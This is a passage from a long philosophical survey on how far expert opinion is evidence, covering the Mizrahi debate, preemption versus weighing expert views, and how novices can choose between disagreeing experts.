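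Seidel (2016), in *The Real Struggle*, replies that this conclusion is true but uninteresting, and that the textbooks Mizrahi set out to refute clearly meant more than predictions. One of them tells students that it is reasonable to believe their professors, who mostly teach what is already known. If Mizrahi means only predictions, he does not address the textbooks' claim. But Hinton's version is less trivial than Seidel allows, because newspapers and governments often consult experts for predictions.

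Seidel and Hinton also disagree about football. Seidel had assumed that football experts predict results much better than people who toss coins. Hinton checked the record of Mark Lawrenson, a former player who predicted scores for the BBC against a different celebrity guest each week. In the 2014–15 season Lawrenson won 17 of these contests, lost 17 and drew four. Seidel replied that he had compared experts with coin tossers, not fans, and that he would expect his own predictions to beat the coin tosses of his three-year-old nephew, who knew nothing about the teams. Both can be right, because an expert may do much better than chance but no better than an interested amateur. The expert's prediction is then useful to someone who knows nothing about football, but of almost no use to a fan.

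### Whether the argument defeats itself

Mizrahi did not run any of the studies he cites. Seidel objects that Mizrahi must therefore rely on experts, the psychologists who study expertise, to show that experts are unreliable. Seidel finds the same problem in one of Mizrahi's examples. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Mizrahi says they were wrong because other experts tried to repeat the result and failed, but he knows about those failures only because the experts reported them.

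Mizrahi replies that he is not taking anyone's opinion on trust. He distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing P because an expert judges that P, from professional trust, which is relying on someone to do a job properly. He trusts the psychologists to have assigned people to groups at random and followed the other rules of a good experiment. He accepts their results because a sound procedure produced them.

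The philosopher David Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, finds this defence weak. He argues that Mizrahi has only the experimenters' word that the experiments took place and came out as described. He also asks why evidence and procedures should work well for Mizrahi if they so often mislead the experts who use them.

Mizrahi's distinction is useful, but by drawing it he concedes most of what his critics wanted. If he may believe a result because competent researchers report having found it, so may everyone else. The reader in the opening example, who hears from a cancer specialist that laetrile does not work, is relying on this kind of report. Mizrahi's argument would then apply only to expert judgement that no tested result supports. Hinton suggests a similar reply to the charge of self-defeat. One can consistently say that people who know how to run studies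 have found that people who predict elections are often wrong.

### Botting on the first premise

Botting mainly objects to the first premise, which the other critics had not challenged. He thinks Mizrahi ignores how confidently the expert speaks. An appeal to expert opinion should be "doubt-preserving", meaning that it should leave the listener no more certain than the expert was. If an economist offers a forecast as a best guess, the listener has a reason to treat it as one. The appeal is not a bad one if the forecast turns out to be false, because neither the economist nor the listener was entitled to be sure. Similarly, Botting would not believe the time on Mizrahi's watch, but he would accept a bet at even odds that it was right.

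In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, Mizrahi replies that Botting confuses how well the premises support a conclusion with how strongly someone believes it. "Few Americans are billionaires, and Jeff Bezos is an American, so Jeff Bezos is a billionaire" is a weak argument, no matter how sure people are that Bezos is a billionaire. Mizrahi adds that an appeal to an expert is supposed to establish that a claim is true, not that the expert suspects it is.

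Botting's argument is the stronger one here when experts state probabilities, since "P is 60 percent likely" is a conclusion about P, not about anyone's state of mind. But his rule only sets an upper limit on the listener's confidence. He assumes that forecasters speak tentatively, whereas Tetlock's experts sometimes called an outcome certain, and about a quarter of those outcomes never happened. A listener who was as confident as those experts would have followed Botting's rule and still been far too confident.

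Botting also points out that many of Mizrahi's studies compare experts with novices rather than with chance. If an expert and a novice are both right 90 percent of the time, the expert's word is good evidence, even if the listener could have done without it. Mizrahi answers that novices know nothing about the subject, so they must be guessing, and guesses are right half the time. But most people know something about their own taxes, and a guess is right half the time only when there are two equally likely answers. Guessing among Tetlock's three outcomes would be right a third of the time.

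Before this exchange with Botting, Mizrahi had made another argument, based on bias. For *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he searched a research database for studies comparing biases in experts and novices. He found 17, and none reported that experts were immune. For example, some experts, like novices, choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. He concludes that freedom from bias can't justify trust in experts either.

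This is a good reply to the claim that training makes people objective, but few defenders of experts need to claim that much. A biased judgement can still be right most of the time, just as a bathroom scale that reads half a kilo too heavy can still distinguish a child from an adult. Some of the studies in Mizrahi's own survey also found experts less biased than novices. Fingerprint examiners, for instance, were more resistant to misleading suggestions about whether two prints matched.

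### When intuition can be trusted

Mizrahi and his critics argue about experts in general, but the evidence on expert judgement varies greatly by task. Two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tried to explain why. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without being able to say how. They spent several years looking for where they disagreed and found little disagreement. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions.

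Expert intuition needs two conditions to be reliable. The first is a regular environment, where the things an expert can observe are reliably connected with what happens next. The connection does not have to be certain, since poker involves a lot of luck but a good player can still learn which hands usually win. The second is long practice with prompt and clear feedback, so that the expert can learn which signs matter. Confidence is not enough, because people can be very sure of intuitions that they had no chance to learn.

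The conditions apply to tasks, not whole professions, so the same person may meet them in one part of a job but not in another. This helps explain why the neuropsychologists missed the faked brain damage. They may have given the same tests for years, but a clinician fooled by a faker usually never finds out, and so has no way to improve.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict the next day or two. The atmosphere follows physical laws, and forecasters soon learn whether it rained. Good computer models also help. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a 30 percent chance of rain, it rained about 30 percent of the time. But forecasters cannot tell whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months away, because small uncertainties about today's weather grow too large by then.

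Long-range political prediction meets neither condition. Revolutions and wars are rare and have different causes, so the lessons of one may not apply to the next. Someone who predicts what a country will be like in ten years has to wait ten years for feedback, and can then say that the prediction was nearly right or only early. A forecaster could work for a whole career and get very little useful practice. Sagan's forecast about the smoke from Kuwait had a better scientific basis, but nobody had been able to practise on earlier fires of that size.

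A scientist's feel for lab work is likely to be more reliable than the same scientist's hunch about which theory will prove right, because lab work gives faster and more regular feedback. A biologist finds out within days whether a cell culture has grown, and after some years may sense that a sample is contaminated before any test confirms it. But whether a new theory is right can take decades to settle, and many published findings are never tested again.

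Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but much of what experts say does not depend on it. An astronomer predicts the date of an eclipse by calculating it from a well-tested theory, so her first prediction would be as reliable as her later ones.

### Predicting which findings will hold up

Researchers have tested scientists' hunches by asking them which experiments will replicate, meaning that another team will get the same result when it repeats them. In some projects, scientists trade on a prediction market, where they buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates. The price of a contract serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

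Colin Camerer, whose earlier work on experts' poor predictions Mizrahi cites, led one such project. In 2018 he and his colleagues published replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, or 62 percent, and traders in the market had put the average chance of replication at 63 percent. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled the results of four projects, including this one, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. Traders correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate in 73 percent of cases.

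About half of the 103 findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. If the markets were equally good at spotting successes and failures, their prediction that a finding would replicate had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. That is much stronger evidence than Mizrahi's 55 percent would imply, but it is far from conclusive, and it reflects the combined judgement of many scientists rather than that of an individual.

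Expertise may account for only part of this success. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues gave people without training in the field short descriptions of 27 social science studies. The participants predicted 59 percent of the outcomes correctly, and 67 percent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. The markets covered a different set of studies, so the comparison is rough. Adam Altmejd and colleagues built a statistical model from features of the original studies, such as the number of participants, and it was right about 70 percent of the time, close to the markets' rate.

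Scientists seem to find it harder to predict the result of a new experiment. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of summaries of recent papers, one real and one with the result changed. The neuroscientists picked the real one 63 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for AI language models and 50 percent for guessing. Mizrahi's doubts are reasonable for this kind of judgement, because an expert's hunch about an experiment that nobody has run is only weak evidence.

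The replication projects are also evidence against trusting a scientist just for having published a result. In the fields they covered, about half of the findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies. A listener therefore needs to know whether an expert is making a prediction, describing one team's finding, or reporting something that other teams have confirmed.

Cold fusion went through all of these stages. Before 1989 a chemist who thought it might work had only a hunch. In March of that year Fleischmann and Pons reported an experiment, which made the claim worth testing, but the evidence still came from one team. Within months many laboratories had tried to repeat the experiment, and most had found nothing. A physicist who then told a neighbour that cold fusion did not work was reporting those results, so her own skill at prediction hardly mattered.

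## Whether to adopt an expert's view or weigh it against your own

The physicist's neighbour may already have an opinion about cold fusion, perhaps because he once read about a laboratory that seemed to have produced it. When she tells him that cold fusion does not work, he could weigh her word against what he has read, as Bayes' rule recommends. He could also adopt her view and stop using his own reasons, which philosophers call preemption.

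### From obeying the law to believing an expert

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wanted to explain the authority of laws and governments. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it. She doesn't weigh the law against her hurry or the price of a ticket. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz calls his account the service conception because authorities serve people by helping them do what they already had reason to do. People should normally obey an authority when following its directives would help them act on those reasons better than judging each case for themselves.

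In her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) defines preemption in the same terms: when an authority believes something, that fact "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it and does not simply join them. The novice still remembers those reasons but no longer counts them. The paper gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make someone an authority for me. The first is that I judge, as conscientiously as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what this person believes than by working it out myself. The second is that I judge, in the same way, that I am more likely to end up with a belief that survives my own later reflection.

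The philosopher Arnon Keren accepts preemption but thinks the parallel with the law is incomplete. A law can create a new reason, such as a reason to drive on the left. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren argues that an expert's word can't do this, because it is a good reason to believe a claim only if the expert has good reasons of her own. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) similarly separates expertise from authority on a particular question. Such authority depends on whether the expert's belief about that question is well founded. By this standard, Benjamin Spock was an expert on babies but not an authority on how they should sleep.

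### The track-record argument

Raz's example is a person who must decide whether to sell some shares and who has the advice of a financial expert. His argument for adopting the expert's view runs:

- On questions of this kind, the expert is right more often than the novice.
- The novice has no other information about which of them is right this time.
- A novice who weighs the expert's view against her own will sometimes side with herself.
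- In those cases she will make more mistakes than the expert.
- So she will be right most often if she adopts the expert's view every time.

Some invented figures show how much she can lose. Suppose the expert is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and the novice on 60 percent, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they would do as follows:

| | Novice right | Novice wrong |
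|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 54 | 36 |
| Expert wrong | 6 | 4 |

The expert and the novice disagree on 42 of the 100 questions, and the expert is right on 36 of those, or about 86 percent. If the novice always adopts his view, she gets 90 questions right. If she overrides him in a third of their disagreements, chosen at random, she corrects two of his mistakes but replaces twelve of his right answers with wrong ones, which leaves her with 80. Her judgement is right 60 percent of the time overall but only 14 percent of the time when they disagree, so Raz was wrong to assume that she would make mistakes at her usual rate whenever she overrode him.

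Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on guessing. Suppose a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75 percent of their guesses, and if they do this at random, they are right only 62.5 percent of the time. On this view, a novice who sometimes overrides a better judge makes the same mistake.

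The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, she replies that the argument for it is at most a reason to agree with the expert every time, which a novice could do by giving the expert's opinion enough weight to override her own. The invented figures support this reply. The expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the novice's has one of 1.5, so if both answers were equally likely to begin with, a novice who weighs the opinions correctly always sides with the expert and also gets 90 questions right. She also has a better idea of how sure to be, because she should be 93 percent sure when they agree and 86 percent sure when they don't, while a novice who ignores her own opinion has to be 90 percent sure every time.

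But to weigh the two views correctly, the novice has to know how good her own judgement is. The studies of economists' opinions suggest that people often overrate their own judgement, and a novice who believed she was right 95 percent of the time would override the expert at every disagreement. Preemption may therefore be a useful rule for people who can't trust themselves to weigh well, even if weighing correctly would do better.

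Keren also rejects the track-record argument, although he accepts its conclusion. A shareholder has to sell the shares or keep them, but a believer can also suspend judgement. If the novice in the example did this whenever she disagreed with the expert, she would hold 54 true beliefs and 4 false ones, compared with 90 and 10 if she always deferred. She would avoid six false beliefs but give up 36 true ones. Suspending judgement is therefore better only if a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true one is good.

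Keren adds that being more reliable than a novice is not enough to deserve the novice's belief. Suppose Al is very likely to be wrong about something, and Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Al would do better to believe Sue than himself, but he has no good reason to believe either of them. Zagzebski accepts that her first condition must be qualified for such cases. Tetlock's political forecasters, for instance, might predict more accurately than a particular novice and still not deserve belief.

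### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Preemptive Authority*, the German philosopher Thomas Grundmann defends preemption with an argument that does not depend on counting mistakes. He imagines a pupil called Sara who learns that Einstein denies that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had the same experience and took it into account, so if she weighs it against his conclusion, she counts it twice. Her confidence will then differ from his, and he is much more likely to have judged the evidence correctly. Grundmann treats Einstein's word as an undercutter, like Pollock's red lamp, so Sara should stop relying on how things look to her.

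The argument works only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that he is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. The earlier figures don't meet the first of these conditions, because they assume that the novice's mistakes are independent of the expert's, so the novice has something to add. Sara's opinion may add nothing if it rests only on things the expert has already considered.

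Novices sometimes know things that experts don't. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the debate, retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński. While planning a long flight as a trainee pilot, Bocheński calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and flew off without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but he had no way to know whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Grundmann's first condition covers some of these cases. A patient who knows about an allergy that is missing from her records can use that knowledge, and she should also tell the doctor. If the doctor has heard about the allergy and still recommends a drug, she has less reason to set her judgement against his.

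Grundmann and his colleague Jan Constantin also allow novices to use their own judgement wherever their methods are as good as the expert's. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson can, but on the night itself both can look to see whether it is there. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority even if the layperson confirmed her prediction by seeing the comet. This sounds odd but does no harm, because a layperson who can see the comet doesn't need to rely on anyone else to know it has returned.

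Keren bases his own defence on what it means to trust someone. He argues that someone who checks a speaker's claim against all the other evidence does not really trust the speaker, just as parents who install hidden cameras do not trust their babysitter. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so a listener can trust a speaker a good deal and still take some precautions. Even if Keren is right about what full trust involves, his argument does not establish when an expert deserves it.

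### When an expert says something outrageous

Lackey's main objection is that preemption leaves a novice with no grounds for rejecting an outrageous claim. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has plenty of evidence against this, but under preemption his word replaces it. Lackey also argues that Zagzebski's conditions would make the beliefs of cults and white supremacist groups rational. People who grew up in such a group may sincerely judge that its teachings will survive their reflection, because the group taught them how to reflect.

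Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She argues that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient trusts her own belief that this is wrong more than her judgement that he is an authority. Lackey answers that comparing the two beliefs is the weighing that preemption forbids. Grundmann agrees that if the patient has set aside her own medical reasons, she can't then use them to dismiss the doctor.

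His solution is to limit which reasons preemption replaces. The novice sets aside her reasons about the question itself, such as her own views on medicine, but keeps any evidence from outside the expert's field. This includes what other experts think, whether the expert contradicts himself, and whether his claim conflicts with another science. The patient can infer that her doctor is alone in prescribing 4,000 pills an hour, because she would have heard if it were common. Someone who hears a forecast of raining potatoes can reject it without knowing any meteorology, because potatoes grow underground, where the wind is unlikely to pick them up. If five friends split a bill of €242 and one of them says that each owes €450, he must be wrong, however good he is at sums, because a share can't be larger than the whole.

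Grundmann tests this solution on eight outrageous claims and finds that novices can reject six of them. In the other two, a patient or churchgoer lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other experts think. He accepts that it could then be rational to believe the doctor about the pills, or the pastor about women. On this point Lackey's view is more convincing. Someone who weighs evidence can reject the prescription because it was so improbable to begin with, and that reason seems to hold even in an isolated village.

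In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises the more serious problem of experts who use people's trust to abuse them. Jäger mentions Larry Nassar, a doctor for USA Gymnastics who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. On Grundmann's view, patients may use evidence that a doctor is dishonest, because it is not medical evidence. But a patient's first reason for suspicion may be only that a supposed treatment seems wrong, and an unrestricted rule of preemption would require her to ignore that.

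A strong feeling that an expert is wrong can also mislead. Suppose a rope is tied tightly around the Earth's equator and then lengthened by 12 metres. Most people expect the gap between rope and ground to be almost nothing, but it would be 1.9 metres all the way round. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another that has no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. About 85 percent of people keep their first choice, although switching doubles their chance of winning from one third to two thirds. A novice who rejected whatever sounded absurd would reject both results, along with much of modern physics.

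### Experts as advisers

Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, weighing what an expert says as evidence along with everything else they know. Courts already work this way. Each side calls its own experts, and the jurors have to reach a verdict on all the evidence, which would be pointless if an expert's word were binding on them.

Advisers should also be able to explain their advice. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer specialist called Matilda is off work when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient as her own expert judgement. She knows the diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks she should not have presented it that way because she could not answer questions about it. If an expert's word were all that mattered, her inability to explain the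 diagnosis would not be a problem.

Many novices can't assess the reasons an adviser gives. Lackey mentions someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue and can't judge the reply. She argues that this person is still weighing evidence, but nearly all of it is about the scientist. The scientist's word may then carry so much weight that the listener is almost certain to accept it. So for a complete novice, her model and Grundmann's recommend nearly the same thing.

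Lackey also thinks a good adviser is easier to recognise than a reliable authority, because even a novice can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and is open-minded. These qualities are useful in a hospital's ethics consultant, who helps families think through a decision. They are much weaker evidence that someone is right about whether a drug works, since a person with all of them can easily be wrong about that.

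### Believing something without understanding it

Someone who defers to an expert can have a true belief without knowing why it is true. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant might switch doors only because a mathematician told her to. She will win two thirds of the time, but she won't know what to do if the rules change. If she understands the puzzle, she can see that her first choice is wrong two thirds of the time, and that whenever it is wrong, a host who knows where the car is leaves it behind the other door. She can also work out that switching gives no advantage if the host doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the other doors at random, and happens not to reveal it.

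Jäger bases an objection to preemption on this difference. Understanding a subject involves seeing how the reasons for and against a claim fit together, and a novice who has set her own reasons aside can't do that. Teachers usually want their pupils to see where their reasoning went right and wrong, rather than drop it and copy down the answer. Some of the best teachers may not have an answer to pass on. Jäger calls them Socratic authorities, after Socrates, who claimed to know very little but helped others to think.

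Grundmann replies that understanding can come after belief. The contestant first believes the mathematician, then checks whether her own reasoning reaches the same conclusion. If it regularly does, she is becoming an expert herself and can start to rely on it. This is a good answer about what to believe, because it would be foolish for her to keep turning down the better odds until she had followed the proof. It also shows that preemption is limited, since she may set her reasons aside when deciding what to believe but has to keep thinking about them if she wants to learn anything.

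### What scientists should believe and what they should work on

If everyone deferred to the best judge in their field, research might come to a halt. Grundmann discusses this problem using the example of two British moral philosophers, Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot. Suppose one was slightly more reliable than the other. If the less reliable one had simply deferred, they would have had nothing left to debate, and philosophy would have been worse off. Grundmann replies that researchers usually have arguments and evidence that their rivals have not yet fully considered, so his first condition for preemption is not met. He thinks that once they had shared all their arguments and evidence, the less reliable one should defer.

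Unlike the physicist's neighbour, a scientist working on her own question has data that other people have not seen and can judge theirs, so she has good reason to weigh her colleagues' opinions against her own. Their disagreement is still evidence that she may have made a mistake. Outside her speciality, she has the same reasons to defer as anyone else.

A scientist who accepts the majority's view can still work on a different one, because working on a hypothesis doesn't require believing it. Grundmann similarly separates what it is rational to believe from what helps inquiry. Suppose ten teams study a disease, and all think one explanation is 90 percent likely and another 10 percent. If all ten work on the favourite, the tenth team will probably add little. If it tests the other explanation instead, it has a one in ten chance of finding something that everyone else would have missed. The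 philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better by dividing its efforts this way than by having everyone use the most promising method.

Researchers may find it hard to spend years on an idea they think is probably wrong, so the people who work on an idea are often those who believe in it. Their enthusiasm can help science, but it can mislead the public. Linus Pauling, for example, could have called for more trials of vitamin C while telling his readers it might do very little for them.

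### Sagan's maxim for scientists and for novices

Sagan's maxim that science has experts but no authorities fits researchers well, since they can believe a leading colleague and still test that colleague's claims. A novice who follows Grundmann's version of preemption can change her mind if other experts disagree or the expert turns out to be dishonest, so she does not treat the expert's word as final either. The Social Science Research Council describes Grundmann's 2026 book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, as taking experts' authority seriously without exempting it from scrutiny by laypeople.

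The maxim is less useful if it means that novices should judge scientific claims on the evidence for themselves. On both Lackey's view and Grundmann's, someone who knows almost nothing about a question has little to weigh against a reliable expert's word. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann goes further and argues that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking is partly to blame for public distrust of experts. He may be right about people who reject relativity because it sounds absurd. But even novices need to think critically about the experts themselves, so that they can find out if one doesn't deserve their trust.

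## How a non-expert can choose between experts

Novices who are willing to defer to an expert still have to decide which one, and apparent experts often contradict each other. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Plato raised an early version of it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

Scientists can judge colleagues in their own field by comparing the colleagues' claims with what they know themselves. A novice either has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust them enough to use them this way. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for similar evidence about experts, and lists five sources:

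- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including credentials such as degrees
- signs of interest or bias
- track records, meaning how often each expert has been right before

### What a debate can show

Experts' arguments depend largely on technical statements that a novice can't check. Even a novice who understands the evidence may be unable to tell how strongly it supports the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection while the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing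 much.

A German television debate shows how a skilled debater can mislead an audience. In January 2019 the lung specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann discussed the legal limit for nitrogen dioxide in city air, which had led some cities to consider banning diesel cars. Köhler argued that the limit made no sense because smokers inhale far more of the gas and would die within months if small amounts were harmful. According to Grundmann, Köhler was quick-witted, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and kept citing numbers and studies. The audience did not know what to think, but Köhler seemed slightly more convincing. Yet Wichmann had researched the gas and Köhler had not, and most specialists agreed with Wichmann. A newspaper later found errors in Köhler's arithmetic about smokers.

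Grundmann concludes that debating skill is almost no evidence of expertise. This seems right for live debates. A written exchange over several months is somewhat better evidence, because both sides have time to look things up, and an expert who still doesn't answer an objection may not have an answer.

### Credentials and conflicts of interest

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Chemists award a doctorate in chemistry when they are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider basic, so the degree is only as good as their judgement. A diploma in astrology shows that its holder knows what astrologers believe, but not that those beliefs are true. Credentials can help a novice rule out people with no training, but they help much less when both experts have good ones. They also reflect past work and do not show whether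 an expert's current views are sound. Peter Duesberg, for example, was a distinguished virologist before he denied that HIV causes AIDS.

If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead people, a novice should trust the other one more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may prefer to sponsor analyses of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a favourable report from a company is weaker evidence for the drug than one from a nonprofit.

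Novices can often find out who paid for a study, but a bias that a whole field shares is much harder to see. For example, researchers in a field that competes with others for grants may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, so a novice who asked more of them would hear the same exaggeration. Ignoring every expert with a stake in the result would not work either, because the people who developed a drug often know the most about it.

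### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. But a novice seems to need expertise to know which of the expert's past claims were true. Goldman answers that a novice may be unable to judge a claim at one time but easily able to judge it later. He imagines someone in 2000 predicting a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether the prediction was true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe could look up and see. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, novices can infer that astronomers have some way of knowing, even without understanding how it works. Similarly, a driver who can't repair a car can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has worked on it.

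Some successes are very unlikely to be luck. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon, for example, had to find a series of steps that worked among countless others that would have failed. Goldman adds that novices who trust experts with a proven record can also trust the people those experts train and recommend.

Novices usually can't use this method directly. A juror can't look up an expert witness's past predictions. Grundmann points out that historians and philosophers rarely make predictions, and that scientists check many of theirs in laboratories, where outsiders can't understand the results. A short record may also reflect luck, especially when someone has picked the best record from a large group. If 1,000 people guess on ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right.

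Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show that even complete and accurate records can mislead people. Simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. In each round they toss the coin, revise their opinions with varying skill, and predict the next toss. They can all see how well the others have predicted so far. In one version the scientists rely only on their own tosses, and in another they also move towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records.

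The scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate on average. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records by luck, and their mistaken opinions spread. Everyone's opinions then became so similar that the records no longer clearly showed who was better. The group did much better when its members listened to no one until round 51. It improved only a little when half of them chose whom to listen to at random.

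Huang's simulated scientists share conclusions but not data, so the effect may be weaker in real science, where colleagues can see each other's evidence. But the simulation still gives novices a reason to be cautious about a scientist who became famous for one early success, even if many colleagues now agree with that scientist.

### When agreement adds evidence

A novice could also count the experts on each side, but this can mislead when some experts merely repeat what others say. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers give a novice no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone does.

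Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. If "X" and "Y" in the formula stand for each expert's believing H, the likelihood ratio of their agreement is:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The part before the multiplication sign is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the part after it is what Y adds. A blind follower agrees with X whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in Y's part are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y repeats only 80 percent of X's opinions but is no more likely to repeat the true ones, because Y's part is then 0.8/0.8, which is still 1.

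Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose X is the expert from the earlier worked example, whose likelihood ratio of 4.5 raised a claim's probability from 20 to 53 percent. If Y is equally accurate and reached the same view independently, the novice should be about 84 percent sure. If Y is a blind follower, the novice should stay at 53 percent. If Y has checked X's reasoning, and agrees with 95 percent of X's true claims but only 60 percent of the false ones, the novice should be 64 percent sure.

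One expert's agreement with another is evidence only if the first is more likely to agree when the second is right than when the second is wrong. This could be the case if the first did a separate experiment, or studied the second's reasons and was ready to reject them. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders. He says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs should not side with the creationists.

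Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects to the principle behind this argument, that opinions wholly dependent on one already counted add nothing. He argues that it is not true in general, that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

Lackey shows how an opinion that depends on someone else's can add evidence. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains the argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. Suppose a novice thinks a leader is equally likely to be a good judge, who endorses 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, or a guesser, who endorses half of each. The leader's endorsement raises a claim's probability from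 50 to 70 percent. If the leader's view is then adopted by a follower who knows nothing about the subject, but who follows 80 percent of good judges and only 40 percent of guessers, the probability rises to about 77 percent.

Goldman's formula gives the same result, because this follower is more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right. The example therefore counts only against the slogan that followers add no evidence, not against the formula. Followers who would accept the leader's views whatever he was like still add no evidence.

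Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them. Suppose diners choose between two restaurants one after another, and each has a private hint that is right two times out of three. If the first two choose the same restaurant, the third has good reason to join them even if her own hint favours the other one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred people may then choose a restaurant because of only two hints, even though each of them chose sensibly.

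### When a scientific consensus is strong evidence

In Goldman's formula, agreement among many scientists is strong evidence for a claim if they would have been much less likely to agree had the claim been false. This condition is most likely to hold when several lines of evidence support the claim and scientists can detect mistakes and are free to dissent.

Agreement among a few scientists who used different methods can be better evidence than agreement among a great many who used the same one. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from how it moves its head, while millions of other people tell it from how the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and everyone else says it is male, the chicken is still about equally likely to be either, because the millions are all reporting the result of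 a single test.

If dissent is dangerous, scientists may agree whether or not a claim is true. After 1948, Soviet biologists who defended genetics could lose their jobs, so their public agreement with Trofim Lysenko was hardly evidence about heredity. Even where dissent is safe, scientists need access to each other's data and methods, the skill to examine them, and some reason to take the trouble, or errors are likely to go unnoticed. A consensus can also form around a claim that few people have tested, as Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found when they investigated the cause of stomach ulcers.

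### The consensus on climate change

Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity is warming the planet. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues published a survey of 3,000 papers chosen at random from about 88,000 on climate published since 2012. Of the 896 papers whose abstracts took a position on human-caused warming, 892 (more than 99 percent) endorsed it and four rejected it. In another 2021 paper, Krista Myers and colleagues reported that 91 percent of the 2,780 Earth scientists they surveyed said the warming was mostly due to human activity. Among 153 scientists whose climate expertise the researchers had confirmed, 98.7 percent said so.

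These percentages do not give the probability that the scientists are right. If they had all relied on the same faulty thermometer, 99 percent agreement would be little better evidence than one scientist's opinion. But they have relied on many kinds of evidence. Weather stations, ships, ocean floats and satellites all show warming. Laboratory experiments have shown since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the mix of carbon isotopes in the air shows that much of the added carbon dioxide comes from fossil fuels. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the air near the ground has warmed, which is what greenhouse gases should cause, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

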